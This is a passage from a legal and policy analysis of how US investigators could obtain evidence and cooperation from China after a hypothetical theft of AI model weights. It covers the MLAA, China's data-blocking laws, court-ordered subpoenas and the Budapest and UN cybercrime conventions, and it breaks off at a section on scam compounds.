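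The agencies wrote that the companies sent their questions through several routes to gain "unauthorized access", and so violated the American developers' terms of use. "Unauthorized access" sounds like section 1030, but breaking a contract is not usually a crime. The agencies also described bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared, so some of the access was paid for. After *Van Buren*, it is doubtful that a customer who may ask a model questions commits a crime by asking them for a forbidden purpose. The Court did not settle whether a written term, as opposed to a technical barrier such as a password, could ever make access unauthorised. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that came back under false names after the developer had banned it.

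Trade secret law also fits distillation poorly. A developer gives its model's answers to every customer, so they are not secret, and both countries generally let people study a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. *USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, briefly notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary trade secret theft.

A request about stolen weights should therefore leave out distillation. Chinese officials deny the distillation accusation and can reasonably say that it describes a breach of contract. If the FBI presented the theft as another case of Chinese companies copying American AI, those officials could refuse to help on the same grounds. A log showing that an intruder copied a terabyte of files from a private server is evidence of a break-in rather than a breach of contract.

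### Hacking charges and espionage charges

The same problem arises if American prosecutors allege that the Chinese state was involved. Suppose the FBI suspects that the broker's first customer was a Chinese government laboratory. Economic espionage would then be the obvious charge, and it carries the longest sentence. But to answer a request based on that charge, Chinese officials would have to collect evidence that their government had benefited from a crime. They could argue that the conduct is not an offence in China, because Article 219-1 does not apply to secrets stolen for a Chinese recipient. The MLAA also lets either country refuse a request that would harm its security.

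A request that describes the theft only as hacking gives Chinese officials fewer reasons to refuse. It would include the time the intruder entered the laboratory's servers, the addresses the files went to and the account later used to advertise them. Chinese officials could compare these facts with Articles 285 and 312 without deciding who benefited or whether the weights were a trade secret. The FBI could request the broker's account records on this basis even if American prosecutors later charged the broker with possessing a stolen trade secret, because the two countries' charges need not match.

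This approach suits an outside hacker better than an insider like Ding, whom prosecutors charged under trade secret law alone. Chinese officials might also suspect that prosecutors would change the charges after getting the evidence. They could point to Ding's case, in which prosecutors added the espionage counts 11 months after the first indictment. They could also justify a refusal by quoting Chhabria, who said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

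The United States could offer to use the evidence only for the crimes named in the request. That would make it easier for Beijing to agree, but American prosecutors might regret the promise if the evidence led to a Chinese intelligence officer. They would give up less if they already doubted that they could prove espionage, and Ding's case gives them some reason for doubt. If the Justice Department wins its appeal, prosecutors will be more inclined to bring espionage charges, and Chinese officials will have more reason to ask for the promise before they help.

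## Whether evidence could cross the border in time

The MLAA already contains part of that promise. Under the *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (The World and Japan Database, 2000), American prosecutors may use Chinese evidence only for the case described in their request, unless China agrees to other uses. It is unclear whether espionage counts added months later would belong to the same case, so Chinese officials might still want the promise stated explicitly.

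Time is the bigger difficulty. Police can pass on leads within hours, but China has often taken far longer to send records that an American court would accept, if it has sent them at all. During the broker's seven days, investigators would have to work mainly from leads.

### The route of a request

If an FBI agent wants to know who pays for the broker's internet connection, the agent and a federal prosecutor take the facts to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which writes a request, adds a Chinese translation and sends it directly to China's Ministry of Justice. The request must summarise the facts, cite the offences and their penalties, describe the evidence and explain its purpose. It also gives a date by which the Americans would like an answer, but the date isn't binding.

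China has a second set of rules, in the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018). The Ministry of Justice checks the form of the request and passes it to a "competent authority", which for hacking would probably be the Ministry of Public Security. If that ministry agrees to help, it assigns the work to a police unit. The results return through the same offices. Any of them may ask for more documents before acting, and the law sets no specific deadlines, only phrases such as "in a timely manner".

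Under the same law, a request for electronic data should state, where necessary, who holds the data and where, according to the National People's Congress. An agent who knows only the broker's screen name can't provide those details. The MLAA also covers requests to identify or locate a person, so the FBI might need one request to find the broker and another for the records.

In urgent cases, the Ministry of Justice may accept a request in another form, perhaps an e-mail, if the Americans confirm it in writing within 15 days. This is the MLAA's most useful provision for a case with a seven-day deadline. But the ministry doesn't have to accept such a request, and one it accepts must still follow the rest of the usual route.

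China may refuse a request for several reasons:

- The conduct is not a crime in China, although the two governments can agree to help anyway.
- The offence is political or purely military, or the request is politically motivated.
- Helping would harm China's sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests".
- The evidence has no substantial connection with the case.

Breaking in to steal model weights and then selling them for cryptocurrency is a crime in both countries and hardly a political offence. The clause on national interests is a more likely obstacle, because it is broad enough for an official to cite the dispute over chips as grounds for refusing a request.

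The 2018 law lets China refuse help when its own authorities are already investigating the same crime, whereas the MLAA lets it only postpone help. An informal tip from the FBI might persuade Chinese police to open a case, which would give China grounds to withhold the evidence from American prosecutors. That might not matter much if China prosecuted the broker itself.

The MLAA obliges China to consult the Americans before refusing a request, to give its reasons after refusing, and to answer reasonable questions about progress. But officials who don't reply face no penalty. Scolaro (2019) points out in *The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance* that nobody outside the two governments enforces or oversees the agreement.

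### Requests made and answered

Neither government appears to publish regular figures. The best ones come from a 2019 lawsuit in which the Justice Department had to explain to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia why it had not used the MLAA. Over the previous decade, it had sent China about 50 requests for bank records and received 15 responses. Most were incomplete, late or without the certification that American courts need, and sometimes China sent only a summary of the records. China therefore answered at most seven of the requests, or about 14%, properly and on time.

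The department also had 40 requests of all kinds pending, including its ten most recent. China's Ministry of Justice said it had sent evidence about financial accounts eight times between 2015 and 2017. This doesn't necessarily contradict the department, which conceded that China had sometimes sent bank records that satisfied prosecutors. The department had a reason to stress the failures, since it wanted the judge to find the MLAA useless.

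In August 2016 the United States asked China for bank records about Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese company that it considered an agent of North Korea. Chinese officials agreed in principle to cooperate, but two weeks later they said they would not. The United States sent a new request in April 2017 and still had no answer 23 months later, when the court ruled in March 2019.

China might answer requests about a hacker more readily than requests about North Korean finance, which is an unusually sensitive subject. But these figures predate August 2022, when China suspended all legal assistance, which it has not publicly resumed.

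Defendants depend on the same channel. In September 2021 the American government asked China, on behalf of the defendant Feng Tao, to let lawyers question four defence witnesses, according to Robinson's *Memorandum and Order*. The MLAA gives private people no right to obtain evidence. If police arrested the broker abroad and an American court tried the case, defence lawyers could complain that they could not get evidence in the broker's favour from China.

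### China's blocking laws

The FBI might prefer to ask the Chinese internet company directly. Three Chinese laws forbid the company to answer without permission:

- Article 4 of the 2018 law on legal assistance says that, without approval, nobody in China may "provide to a foreign state evidentiary materials or assistance" of the kinds it covers. It also bars foreigners from carrying out criminal proceedings there without approval, so an FBI agent could not lawfully take a statement from the broker's landlord.
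- Article 36 of the Data Security Law says that organisations and individuals "must not provide data stored within the mainland territory" to foreign courts or police without approval. The law defines data as any record in electronic or other form, which would include both server logs and model weights. The translation is in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).
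- Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information, such as the name and telephone number behind an account. Its wording, in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*, again makes disclosure depend on "the approval of the competent authority".

The articles in the two data laws don't name the authority that gives approval. In a criminal case, the natural route is through the Ministry of Justice and then the police, prosecutors or courts, as set out in the 2018 law. According to the lawyer Andy Liao, seven Chinese bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, issued trial rules in April 2024 for applying that law.

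A company that breaks Article 36 risks a fine of up to one million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach five million yuan, and the authorities can suspend its business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the responsible employees up to 500,000 yuan. Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access*, a Chinese summary of these rules, recommends that companies tell foreign police to use official channels, and the penalties give them good reason to do so.

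A company willing to share evidence could have the same problem. Ropes & Gray's *China Enacted Blocking Statute for International Criminal Judicial Assistance* (2019) warned that the 2018 law could complicate disclosures to foreign law enforcement. If a Chinese cloud company found the stolen weights on its servers and wanted to tell the FBI, it would probably have to ask Beijing for permission first.

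China's law on state secrets also limits what officials can share. It covers some information about criminal investigations, and anyone who illegally gives state secrets to foreigners can go to prison for life in the worst cases. A Chinese officer would therefore need clearance before sharing a case file. China separately controls the export of what the Data Security Law calls "important data", a category that government departments define in their own catalogues.

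China has added more rules since 2025. One, summarised in China Law & Practice's *State Council, Provisions for Handling Foreign-Related Intellectual Property Disputes* (2025), forbids anyone to gather evidence in mainland China in a way that violates Chinese law. It could easily apply to private investigators the laboratory hired to look for the broker. In April 2026 the State Council also gave the Ministry of Justice power to identify foreign claims of jurisdiction as unlawful, and nobody may help carry out a claim it has identified. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says the 2018 law still governs evidence for foreign proceedings, so the newer rules probably change little for an ordinary request about a hacker.

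Chinese police can still get the records for themselves, because Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police lawfully need data to investigate a crime. They could probably learn the broker's name quickly, but the FBI would need China's permission to receive the underlying records.

### Subpoenas to three Chinese banks

American courts can sometimes order a Chinese company to hand over records despite these laws. In December 2017 the United States issued subpoenas to three Chinese banks for records about a company it suspected of being a front for a North Korean business. The banks, which were not accused of a crime, replied that Chinese law allowed them to disclose the records only through the MLAA. China's Ministry of Justice promised to process any American request promptly.

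The Americans refused to send a legal assistance request. American officials travelled to China twice for talks but reached no agreement, and in November 2018 the government asked the district court to enforce the subpoenas. Chief Judge Beryl Howell ordered the banks to comply in March 2019. In April she held them in contempt and fined each one $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines while they appealed. On 30 July an appeals court upheld her orders in *In re: Sealed Case* (2019), in an opinion by Judge Tatel.

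The court first found that it had power over all three banks. Two had accepted the authority of American courts when they opened branches in the United States. The third had no branch there, but the court found that it was enough that the bank kept accounts at American banks to handle payments in dollars.

The judges then weighed the interests of the two countries, a practice lawyers call comity. In 1987 the same appeals court had refused to punish a foreign bank in a similar position. Tatel called the new decision "a hard call" and accepted that the banks had acted in good faith and that obeying would break Chinese law. But he reached a different result because the investigation concerned North Korea's nuclear weapons, a much weightier matter than the money laundering in the 1987 case. Past requests had also gone unanswered, which suggested that the MLAA would not produce the documents.

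Prosecutors could use the ruling in a case of stolen weights, but they would need new evidence for both of its main reasons. They would have to persuade a judge that the theft was a threat to national security and not only a crime against a company. They would also have to argue that Chinese help was worthless, possibly while FBI agents were in Beijing asking for it.

Jurisdiction could also be a problem. An American court might have jurisdiction over a large Chinese cloud company with American customers, but not over a small hosting firm that does business only in China. The power that prosecutors used against the third bank applies only to foreign banks with accounts in the United States, though Congress widened it in 2021 to cover every account at such a bank. That power could help if the broker converted cryptocurrency into money at one of these banks, but it would not reveal who rented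 a server.

The threat of punishment in China also affects some companies more than others. Judge Howell doubted that China would severely punish banks in which the state held large stakes. A private hosting firm would have less protection. After two weeks, an American fine of $50,000 a day would add up to roughly the highest fine for breaking Article 36, but losing a Chinese business licence could be far worse than either fine.

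Even where a court has jurisdiction, the method is slow. More than 19 months passed between the subpoenas and the appeal ruling, and the ruling did not produce any records. The method might eventually help convict the broker, but it could not help anyone find the files within a week.

### What the United States can send

Evidence may also have to go from the United States to China. China doesn't extradite its citizens, so if the broker is Chinese, any trial would most likely be in China. Chinese prosecutors would then need American evidence that somebody broke into the laboratory and copied the weights.

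The laboratory can volunteer its own server logs, but the broker's private messages are harder to share. American law generally forbids communications companies such as e-mail providers to give foreign governments the content of customers' messages. Chinese police would have to send a request under the MLAA, and American prosecutors would then have to show a judge probable cause to get a search warrant. In 2013 President Obama's surveillance review panel estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Providers may voluntarily give foreign police other records, such as an account holder's name, but they don't have to.

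Some allies have a faster route under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the United States make agreements allowing foreign authorities to send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. China does not, and it is unlikely to get one soon because the Attorney General must certify that the other country strongly protects privacy and civil liberties.

Grand juries, which decide whether to bring serious federal charges, work in secret. Prosecutors usually need a court order to give a grand jury's evidence to a foreign prosecutor. If an intelligence agency identified the broker, the FBI would also have to remove anything that might reveal how the agency did it.

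The Justice Department's bulk data rule, which took effect in April 2025, would probably do little to impede evidence sharing. It restricts business deals that would give China and five other countries access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health, financial or location records. Model weights are not in that category. The rule also exempts official U.S. government business, which should cover evidence that the FBI sends.

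The laboratory's reluctance to reveal its safeguards could be a bigger obstacle. The United States can ask China to keep a request confidential, but the MLAA doesn't clearly stop one Chinese ministry from showing it to another. The 2018 law lists the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, among the bodies that may handle requests, so the ministry could lawfully receive a description of the laboratory's defences.

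The MLAA's limits on use give some protection, but only to the country that supplies the evidence. If Chinese police seized the weights at the FBI's request, they would have to tell the Americans who was keeping them, but the agreement would not require China to delete its copies. If China asked the United States for the laboratory's logs, it could use them only for the case in its request, and the Americans could attach further conditions. The laboratory might therefore give the FBI a short description for the first message and hold back its security records until China formally asked for them. This would be safer but slower, and China could still break the conditions.

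### The seven days, step by step

The table assumes a one-terabyte model, a line that carries one gigabit per second and a broker who will publish the files after seven days.

| Step | Time | Likely result by day seven |
|---|---|---|
| The broker sends one copy to a buyer | 2.2 hours | About 75 copies, one after another |
| The FBI asks an American provider to preserve records | Same day | A saved copy, which the FBI can read only with a warrant or other order |
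| The FBI asks Chinese police informally about the broker | Hours, if they want to help | Perhaps a name or a search |
| The United States sends an urgent MLAA request | Probably days, with written confirmation up to 15 days later | A request in the Ministry of Justice's hands |
| China sends certified records | Probably months or years | Nothing |
| An American provider's messages reach Chinese police | About ten months, by the 2013 average | Nothing |
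| A court forces a Chinese company to produce records | More than 19 months in the banks' case, without records | Nothing |

The informal question is the only step that could plausibly lead to the broker in time. In July 2026 the Ministry of Public Security said it would improve how it shares leads and investigates cases jointly with other countries' police, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026), but the statement was general and did not mention hacking. If Chinese officers did search the broker's flat on day three, they would gather evidence under Chinese law for their own case, and the MLAA request could follow.

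An urgent preservation request could save evidence for a later trial, though it would not stop anyone from copying the weights. It matters most for the servers in the third country, where a host may wipe a disk as soon as the customer stops paying. A copy of that disk could contain the weights and a record of who downloaded them. An American e-mail provider could also save the broker's messages before the broker deleted them. Payments in a currency such as Bitcoin are recorded permanently on a public ledger, so they don't require a request, but an exchange's records of who owns an account do.

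Chinese law already requires network operators to keep their logs for at least six months, which makes an urgent preservation request less necessary there. Such a request could still protect the contents of a rented server or a chat account, but the MLAA has no procedure for preserving computer data. The FBI would have to rely on Chinese officers' goodwill or on one of the round-the-clock contact networks that some treaties create.

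Six months is also short compared with how long China has taken with some requests. By the time of the court's ruling, the second request about Dandong Hongxiang had gone unanswered for almost two years. An American provider's saved copy also lasts about six months at most, because the 90-day period can be extended only once. If Chinese police did nothing in the first week, the FBI would have until about the sixth month to persuade them to save the broker's connection records. After that, the company could lawfully delete them.

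## What the Budapest and UN cybercrime conventions would add

Two cybercrime treaties provide a quick way to save computer data before a company deletes it, which the MLAA lacks, but neither treaty binds both countries. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention of 2001, which China has not joined. China has signed the UN Convention of 2024 but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed it. If both countries ratified the UN Convention, the FBI could call a Chinese contact point at any hour and ask it to save the broker's records. But getting those records into an American court would be almost as hard as it is now, because China could refuse on much the same grounds.

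### The Budapest Convention and China's objections

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the Budapest Convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. The Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. Each party must make certain acts crimes, including breaking into computers, selling hacking tools and copying copyrighted works on a commercial scale. It must also let its police order companies to save data and hand it over, and run a 24-hour contact point that answers other parties' urgent requests.

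These rules already help with one part of the hypothetical theft. If the buyer rented servers in a country that has joined, the FBI can ask that country to have the disk saved for at least 60 days, whatever China does.

China's main legal objection is to article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, which lets police in one country read data stored in another without asking the other government, as long as someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. Suppose one of the broker's American customers confesses and gives FBI agents access to an account whose files are on a server in Shanghai. If China were a party, the agents could copy the files immediately.

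Chinese officials hold that a state governs the networks and data on its territory much as it governs its land, an idea they call cyber sovereignty. On this view, foreign police need the state's permission to obtain data there, even if the customer consents. In its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, China's government proposed that no state should obtain data in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission. Police who needed such data would have to use legal assistance. China's blocking laws apply the same principle to data in China.

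The other objection is that China had no part in writing the treaty. In its strategy on cyberspace cooperation, as quoted by EU Cyber Direct, China promises support for "UN effort on fighting cyber crimes", and it has repeatedly backed Russian attempts to start a new treaty at the UN. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) identifies a UN-based treaty as China's primary objective in the negotiations that followed.

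Benin, Fiji and Rwanda all joined the Budapest Convention recently without having helped write it. But a country outside the Council of Europe can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it, so the United States could keep China out. Article 32(b) never lets police override a refusal, so it is narrower than the objection makes it sound. China seems to be defending a principle more than avoiding a practical harm, so it is unlikely to change its mind for the sake of a few hacking cases.

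### From a Russian proposal to Hanoi

Russia, which rejects the Budapest Convention for similar reasons, proposed a UN treaty in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to set up a negotiating committee, despite opposition from the United States and the European Union. According to *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), many countries mainly wanted a way to collect and share electronic evidence, and they got one with a wide scope. Before the committee agreed on the text in August 2024, Iran forced votes on removing human rights language and lost.

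The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The adopted text is less sweeping than the one Russia first proposed. Much of its wording is close to that of the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties, as a Council of Europe comparison shows. One important difference is that the UN Convention has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's article 32(b).

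The UN convention gained 72 signatories, including China, in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, was too optimistic when it thought at the time of the signing that reaching 40 ratifications "should not take long".

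The European Union has moved faster than most. Its parliament consented to the treaty by 497 votes to 91 in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2026), and the member governments approved it in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1347* (2026). But the EU's own ratification won't count towards the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. Even if all 18 EU members that have signed also ratified, the total would be only 21.

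China had not ratified the UN convention as of October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*), and its legislature has no public date for a vote. The closest thing to a step toward ratification is a draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published in January 2026. CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026) treats the draft as a follow-up to the treaty. That may be right, since states often change their laws before they ratify. But the law has been on China's legislative agenda since 2021, three years before the treaty existed, and in February 2026 it still had no date for a vote, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

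When other countries signed in Hanoi, the State Department said only that the United States "continues to review the treaty", according to SC Media's *US absence from UN cybercrime treaty praised by groups over privacy abuse*. The department does not appear to have taken a firmer position since. The United States can sign until 31 December 2026 or join later by accession. The Senate is a bigger obstacle than the deadline, because ratification would need a two-thirds majority there.

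### Which parts of the theft the UN Convention covers

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) applies most directly to the break-in. Article 7 requires each party to make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". A party may limit the offence to intruders who get past security measures, as Azerbaijan has done. Such a limit might exclude somebody who reached a model by guessing its location.

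Article 11 applies to people who sell passwords or hacking programs and intend buyers to use them for crimes such as breaking into computers, so it would cover anyone who sold the thieves a password to the laboratory's servers. It probably wouldn't cover the sale of the weights, because a program falls under the article only if it was designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, and a frontier model has many other uses. A broker who retrained the model to attack computers and advertised it for that purpose would be easier to charge.

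Article 13 has "theft" in its title, but it fits the copying of model weights badly because it requires that the victim lose property, and a laboratory still has its files after a thief copies them.

Article 17, on money laundering, may be the best provision to use against the broker. It requires parties to punish people who knowingly acquire, possess or use property that comes from crimes such as illegal access, as far as the basic concepts of their legal systems allow. The treaty defines property as "assets of every kind", including intangible ones, so the stolen weights themselves would arguably be proceeds of crime, and the broker would be handling them. No court has considered this argument, but Chinese prosecutors would recognise it because Article 312 of China's Criminal Law already covers people who resell stolen data.

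Neither treaty makes trade secret theft a crime as such. This matters little when an outsider hacks into the laboratory, but a great deal when an insider had permission to open the files, because prosecutors may then have only trade secret law to rely on, as they did with Linwei Ding.

The UN Convention could still cover evidence in an insider's case if the theft counts as a "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Trade secret theft easily meets this test in the United States, but in China only the aggravated form does. The treaty doesn't specify whose law decides, so Chinese officials could argue that an ordinary case doesn't qualify. The FBI would therefore have reason to stress how much the insider earned or the laboratory lost. Break-ins don't raise this problem because they are among the treaty's own offences, for which parties must share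 electronic evidence whatever the sentence.

### China's proposal for a protocol

In August 2026, China submitted ideas for a protocol, an additional agreement attached to the treaty, that might fill the gap. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), the ideas included intellectual property offences. If these offences included trade secret theft, the protocol would cover an insider who sold weights. China also wants to hold companies liable if they provide technical support or payment services to online criminals and "should have known" about the crimes. That could put pressure on a hosting firm that rented servers to the broker without asking questions.

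The United States would have trouble accepting the rest of the package. China's list also includes online gambling and the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, and Russia's draft also covers extremism and offences involving "historical content". American courts would strike down some of these offences as violations of free speech.

Several governments doubt that the UN treaty needs a protocol. The United States argues that the treaty is still untested in practice, so states should first decide whether they need an addition, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Britain wants proof that existing agreements leave a gap, and Norway opposes new offences for conduct that computers have not materially changed. Model theft might pass Norway's test, since a thief could hardly copy a trillion numbers without a computer.

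A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to start negotiating a protocol. Propp sees it mainly as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Whatever the meeting decides, a protocol is a long way off, because at least 60 states must join the main treaty before its members can consider adopting one. It would bind only the states that chose to join it as well.

### Help within the seven days

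The UN Convention would help most in the first days after a theft. Article 41 requires each party to run a contact point 24 hours a day and provide "immediate assistance" in investigations, including technical advice, preserving data and locating suspects. An FBI agent could call on the first evening, give the broker's screen name and ask Chinese officers to find the person behind it. They would have a duty to help, not just a working relationship with the agent, though the treaty sets no deadline for a reply.

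Article 42 supplies the missing procedure for saving data. The FBI would describe the offence, identify the records and state that a formal request for legal assistance would follow. China could not refuse to preserve evidence of a break-in because the conduct was legal in China. The company would have to keep the data for at least 60 days and, once the formal request arrived, until China decided on it. It therefore could not delete the broker's connection records after six months if the Ministry of Justice was still processing the request.

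Article 43 might help investigators follow the copies. If Chinese police were preserving traffic data at the FBI's request and found that the broker's transmission had passed through a company in another country, they would have to tell the FBI quickly which company it was. If the model was spreading from server to server, that name could be more useful than the broker's own records. The treaty also provides for sharing data in an emergency, but only when there is a significant and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety. A sale of weights would rarely qualify unless the buyer was about to attack something like a hospital.

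The rules on handing over evidence would change least. Where two parties already have a legal assistance treaty, it continues to apply unless they agree to use the UN Convention's provisions instead, so requests to China would normally still go through the MLAA. Switching would gain the United States little, because the UN Convention, like the MLAA, lets a state refuse requests on the broad ground of national interests. That ground applies even to requests to preserve data and to disclose traffic data under article 43. China's blocking laws would also still apply, because each state carries out requests under its own law and need not transfer personal data in breach of its privacy rules.

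The treaty also doesn't settle what happens to the weights after a raid. Article 28 requires each party to give its police the power to copy seized data, keep the copies and make the originals inaccessible. If China confiscated the files at the FBI's request and the FBI asked for them back, China would have to give priority to considering their return, but it could return them and still keep a copy.

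### Extradition and enforcement

Article 37 would apply if the FBI identified the broker and asked China to extradite them. China would refuse if the broker were Chinese. But a party that refuses solely because the suspect is its citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors "without undue delay" if the other country requests it. The prosecutors may drop the case, provided they treat it as they would a comparable domestic one.

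The word "solely" might let China avoid the duty to consider a prosecution. Chinese law requires a country seeking extradition without a treaty to promise that it would extradite people to China in return. The United States generally cannot make that promise, because American law normally allows extradition only under a treaty. China could cite the missing promise when refusing extradition, and the duty might then not apply. Article 37 allows states to use the UN Convention itself as their extradition treaty, which would address this problem, but it doesn't require them to. Vietnam has agreed to do so only with countries that do the same.

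No outside body could force China to comply. The treaty provides for arbitration and then the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both when it joins. All three states that have ratified it opted out. Vietnam also declared that it would carry out the treaty on the basis of cooperation agreements and "the principle of reciprocity". If China made a similar declaration, American requests might again depend on what China got in return, which is what supporters of a treaty hope to avoid.

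A state that wants to leave the UN Convention must give a year's notice. But China could suspend assistance without leaving, as it did under the MLAA in August 2022.

### The critics and their answers

Human rights groups worry much less about hackers than about what else governments might call cybercrime. Freedom House (2025), an American group that monitors political rights, urged states not to sign the UN treaty because it could apply to virtually any offence committed with a computer. This fear comes mainly from the treaty's definition of serious crime. A government that punishes insults to its leader with five years in prison could classify an exile's posts as a serious crime and ask another country for the exile's messages. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, calls the treaty a "Trojan horse" that would make democracies complicit in repression,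 and recommends promoting the Budapest Convention instead.

China's draft cybercrime law gives the critics some support. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) objects to the draft's vague offences and "abusive extraterritorial reach". If China adopts the law and ratifies the treaty, it could treat more acts as crimes and request evidence from more countries.

James Lewis, a former State Department official, thinks these fears are unfounded because the treaty protects human rights. "If the US is serious about cybersecurity, it should ratify the treaty," he told Beard (2025), in *Former cyber diplomat Lewis pushes back on stakeholder concerns*. The text partly supports him, since it does not permit suppressing free expression and lets a state refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that a request is meant to punish someone's political opinions. Others argue that the United States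 can improve the treaty only by staying involved, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The U.S. and UN Cybercrime Convention*.

Lewis has the better argument about what the United States would have to do, since China can already send it requests under the MLAA and American officials could go on refusing the political ones. His argument is weaker for other countries, because the treaty allows a state to refuse an abusive request but doesn't require it to. A government that wanted to please Beijing could hand over a dissident's messages and cite the treaty as its legal basis. That risk exists without American ratification, but ratification would make the treaty more respectable. Whether faster help against hackers would justify that depends partly on how often China would provide it, and the record since 2016 gives little reason for confidence.

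Security researchers, who often look for weaknesses in systems without the owner's permission, also object that article 7 of the UN convention makes no exception for good intentions. Article 11 protects "authorized testing", and article 53 merely suggests that states recognise researchers' work as far as their own laws allow. A researcher who got into the broker's server to check whether the stolen model was real could face prosecution. The criticism is fair, but it is a poor reason to prefer the Budapest Convention, which has nearly the same offence and also lacks a general exception for researchers.

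### The Organized Crime Convention

China and the United States already share one multilateral treaty that could apply, the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which China ratified in 2003 and the United States in 2005. It covers any cross-border crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years if an organised criminal group is involved, though its negotiators had drug cartels and people smugglers in mind. The group must have at least three people who work together over a period of time for material gain. It doesn't need formal ranks or fixed members, so a loose alliance like TeamPCP might count.

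The treaty probably covers the hypothetical theft, because breaking into a laboratory for profit is a serious enough crime under American law. The FBI would need only reasonable grounds to suspect that a group was behind it. The treaty would not apply if an engineer copied and sold the weights alone.

Most of the UN Convention's provisions on extradition and legal assistance come from this older treaty, including the duty to consider prosecuting a citizen whom a state won't extradite. The older treaty also has the same difficulties. The MLAA takes precedence for most requests, both countries have opted out of the International Court of Justice, and the United States has declared that it won't use the treaty as its only basis for extradition.

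| Need | Treaties in force between the two countries | If both joined the UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a thief who acted alone | MLAA only | MLAA, plus a general duty to assist |
| Urgent saving of data | No procedure | At least 60 days, then until China decides on the formal request |
| A contact point at any hour | None under either treaty, though both countries belong to Interpol, which has its own network | Required |
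| Records that an American court can use | MLAA, with broad grounds for refusal | Normally still the MLAA |
| Prosecution of a Chinese citizen in China | China may have to consider it if a group was involved | China may have to consider it for a lone thief too |
| Deletion of seized weights | No duty | No duty |

When China suspended legal assistance in August 2022, it made no exception for organised crime, even though its legislature had ratified the UN convention against organised crime and China had been bound by it for almost 19 years. This is some evidence that a treaty won't keep police talking during a political crisis. It isn't conclusive, because no public record shows the United States invoking the convention during the suspension and China refusing.

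Of the additions, the contact point and the preservation procedure would help most in the broker's first week. The two governments could adopt both without waiting for the UN convention's 40 ratifications, by copying its articles 41 and 42 into a short bilateral arrangement, and could start using it within months. China has already signed the UN convention, and the United States has accepted similar duties under the Budapest Convention, so neither would be agreeing to anything new in principle. A bilateral arrangement would be easier to suspend than a treaty, but the events of 2022 suggest that the difference is small.

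## What China's campaign against scam compounds shows

Even with a treaty, Chinese officials would still have to want the broker caught. Their campaign against scam compounds is the best evidence of when they want to catch criminals abroad. These compounds are guarded sites where workers, many held by force, run online fraud. Since 2023 Chinese police have pursued the people behind them into Myanmar, Thailand, Cambodia and elsewhere, and Chinese courts have sentenced some of those people to death. Nearly all of this effort has concerned crimes against Chinese people, which would not include the theft of an American company's model.

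### How the compounds work

The scam business grew out of gambling. Chinese gangs moved their casinos to Southeast Asia after Xi began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012, and many turned to fraud when China also cracked down on online gambling. During the pandemic, the casinos lost customers and staff because China called many of its citizens home. The gangs then converted empty hotels and casinos into fraud centres and filled them with trafficked workers, according to *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025). The report is by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of dealing with China and is usually critical of Beijing.

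Many of the workers answered fake advertisements for jobs in fields such as online marketing. Armed guards surround the buildings, and workers who miss their quotas or try to escape risk a beating. The usual fraud is "pig butchering", in which a worker befriends a stranger online, often over months, and then recommends a cryptocurrency investment on a platform the gang controls. The gang keeps the money and moves it through thousands of digital wallets. In August 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that gangs were holding 220,000 people as forced labourers in Cambodia and Myanmar alone.

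Scam compounds last because they pay for protection. The Commission cites an estimate that they brought in $43.8 billion in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos in 2023, about 40% of the three countries' combined official GDP. At Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, the local militia gets about $192 million a year from them and passes half to the military government. Authorities that receive this much money from the compounds won't close them just because foreign police ask.

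### The Kokang families

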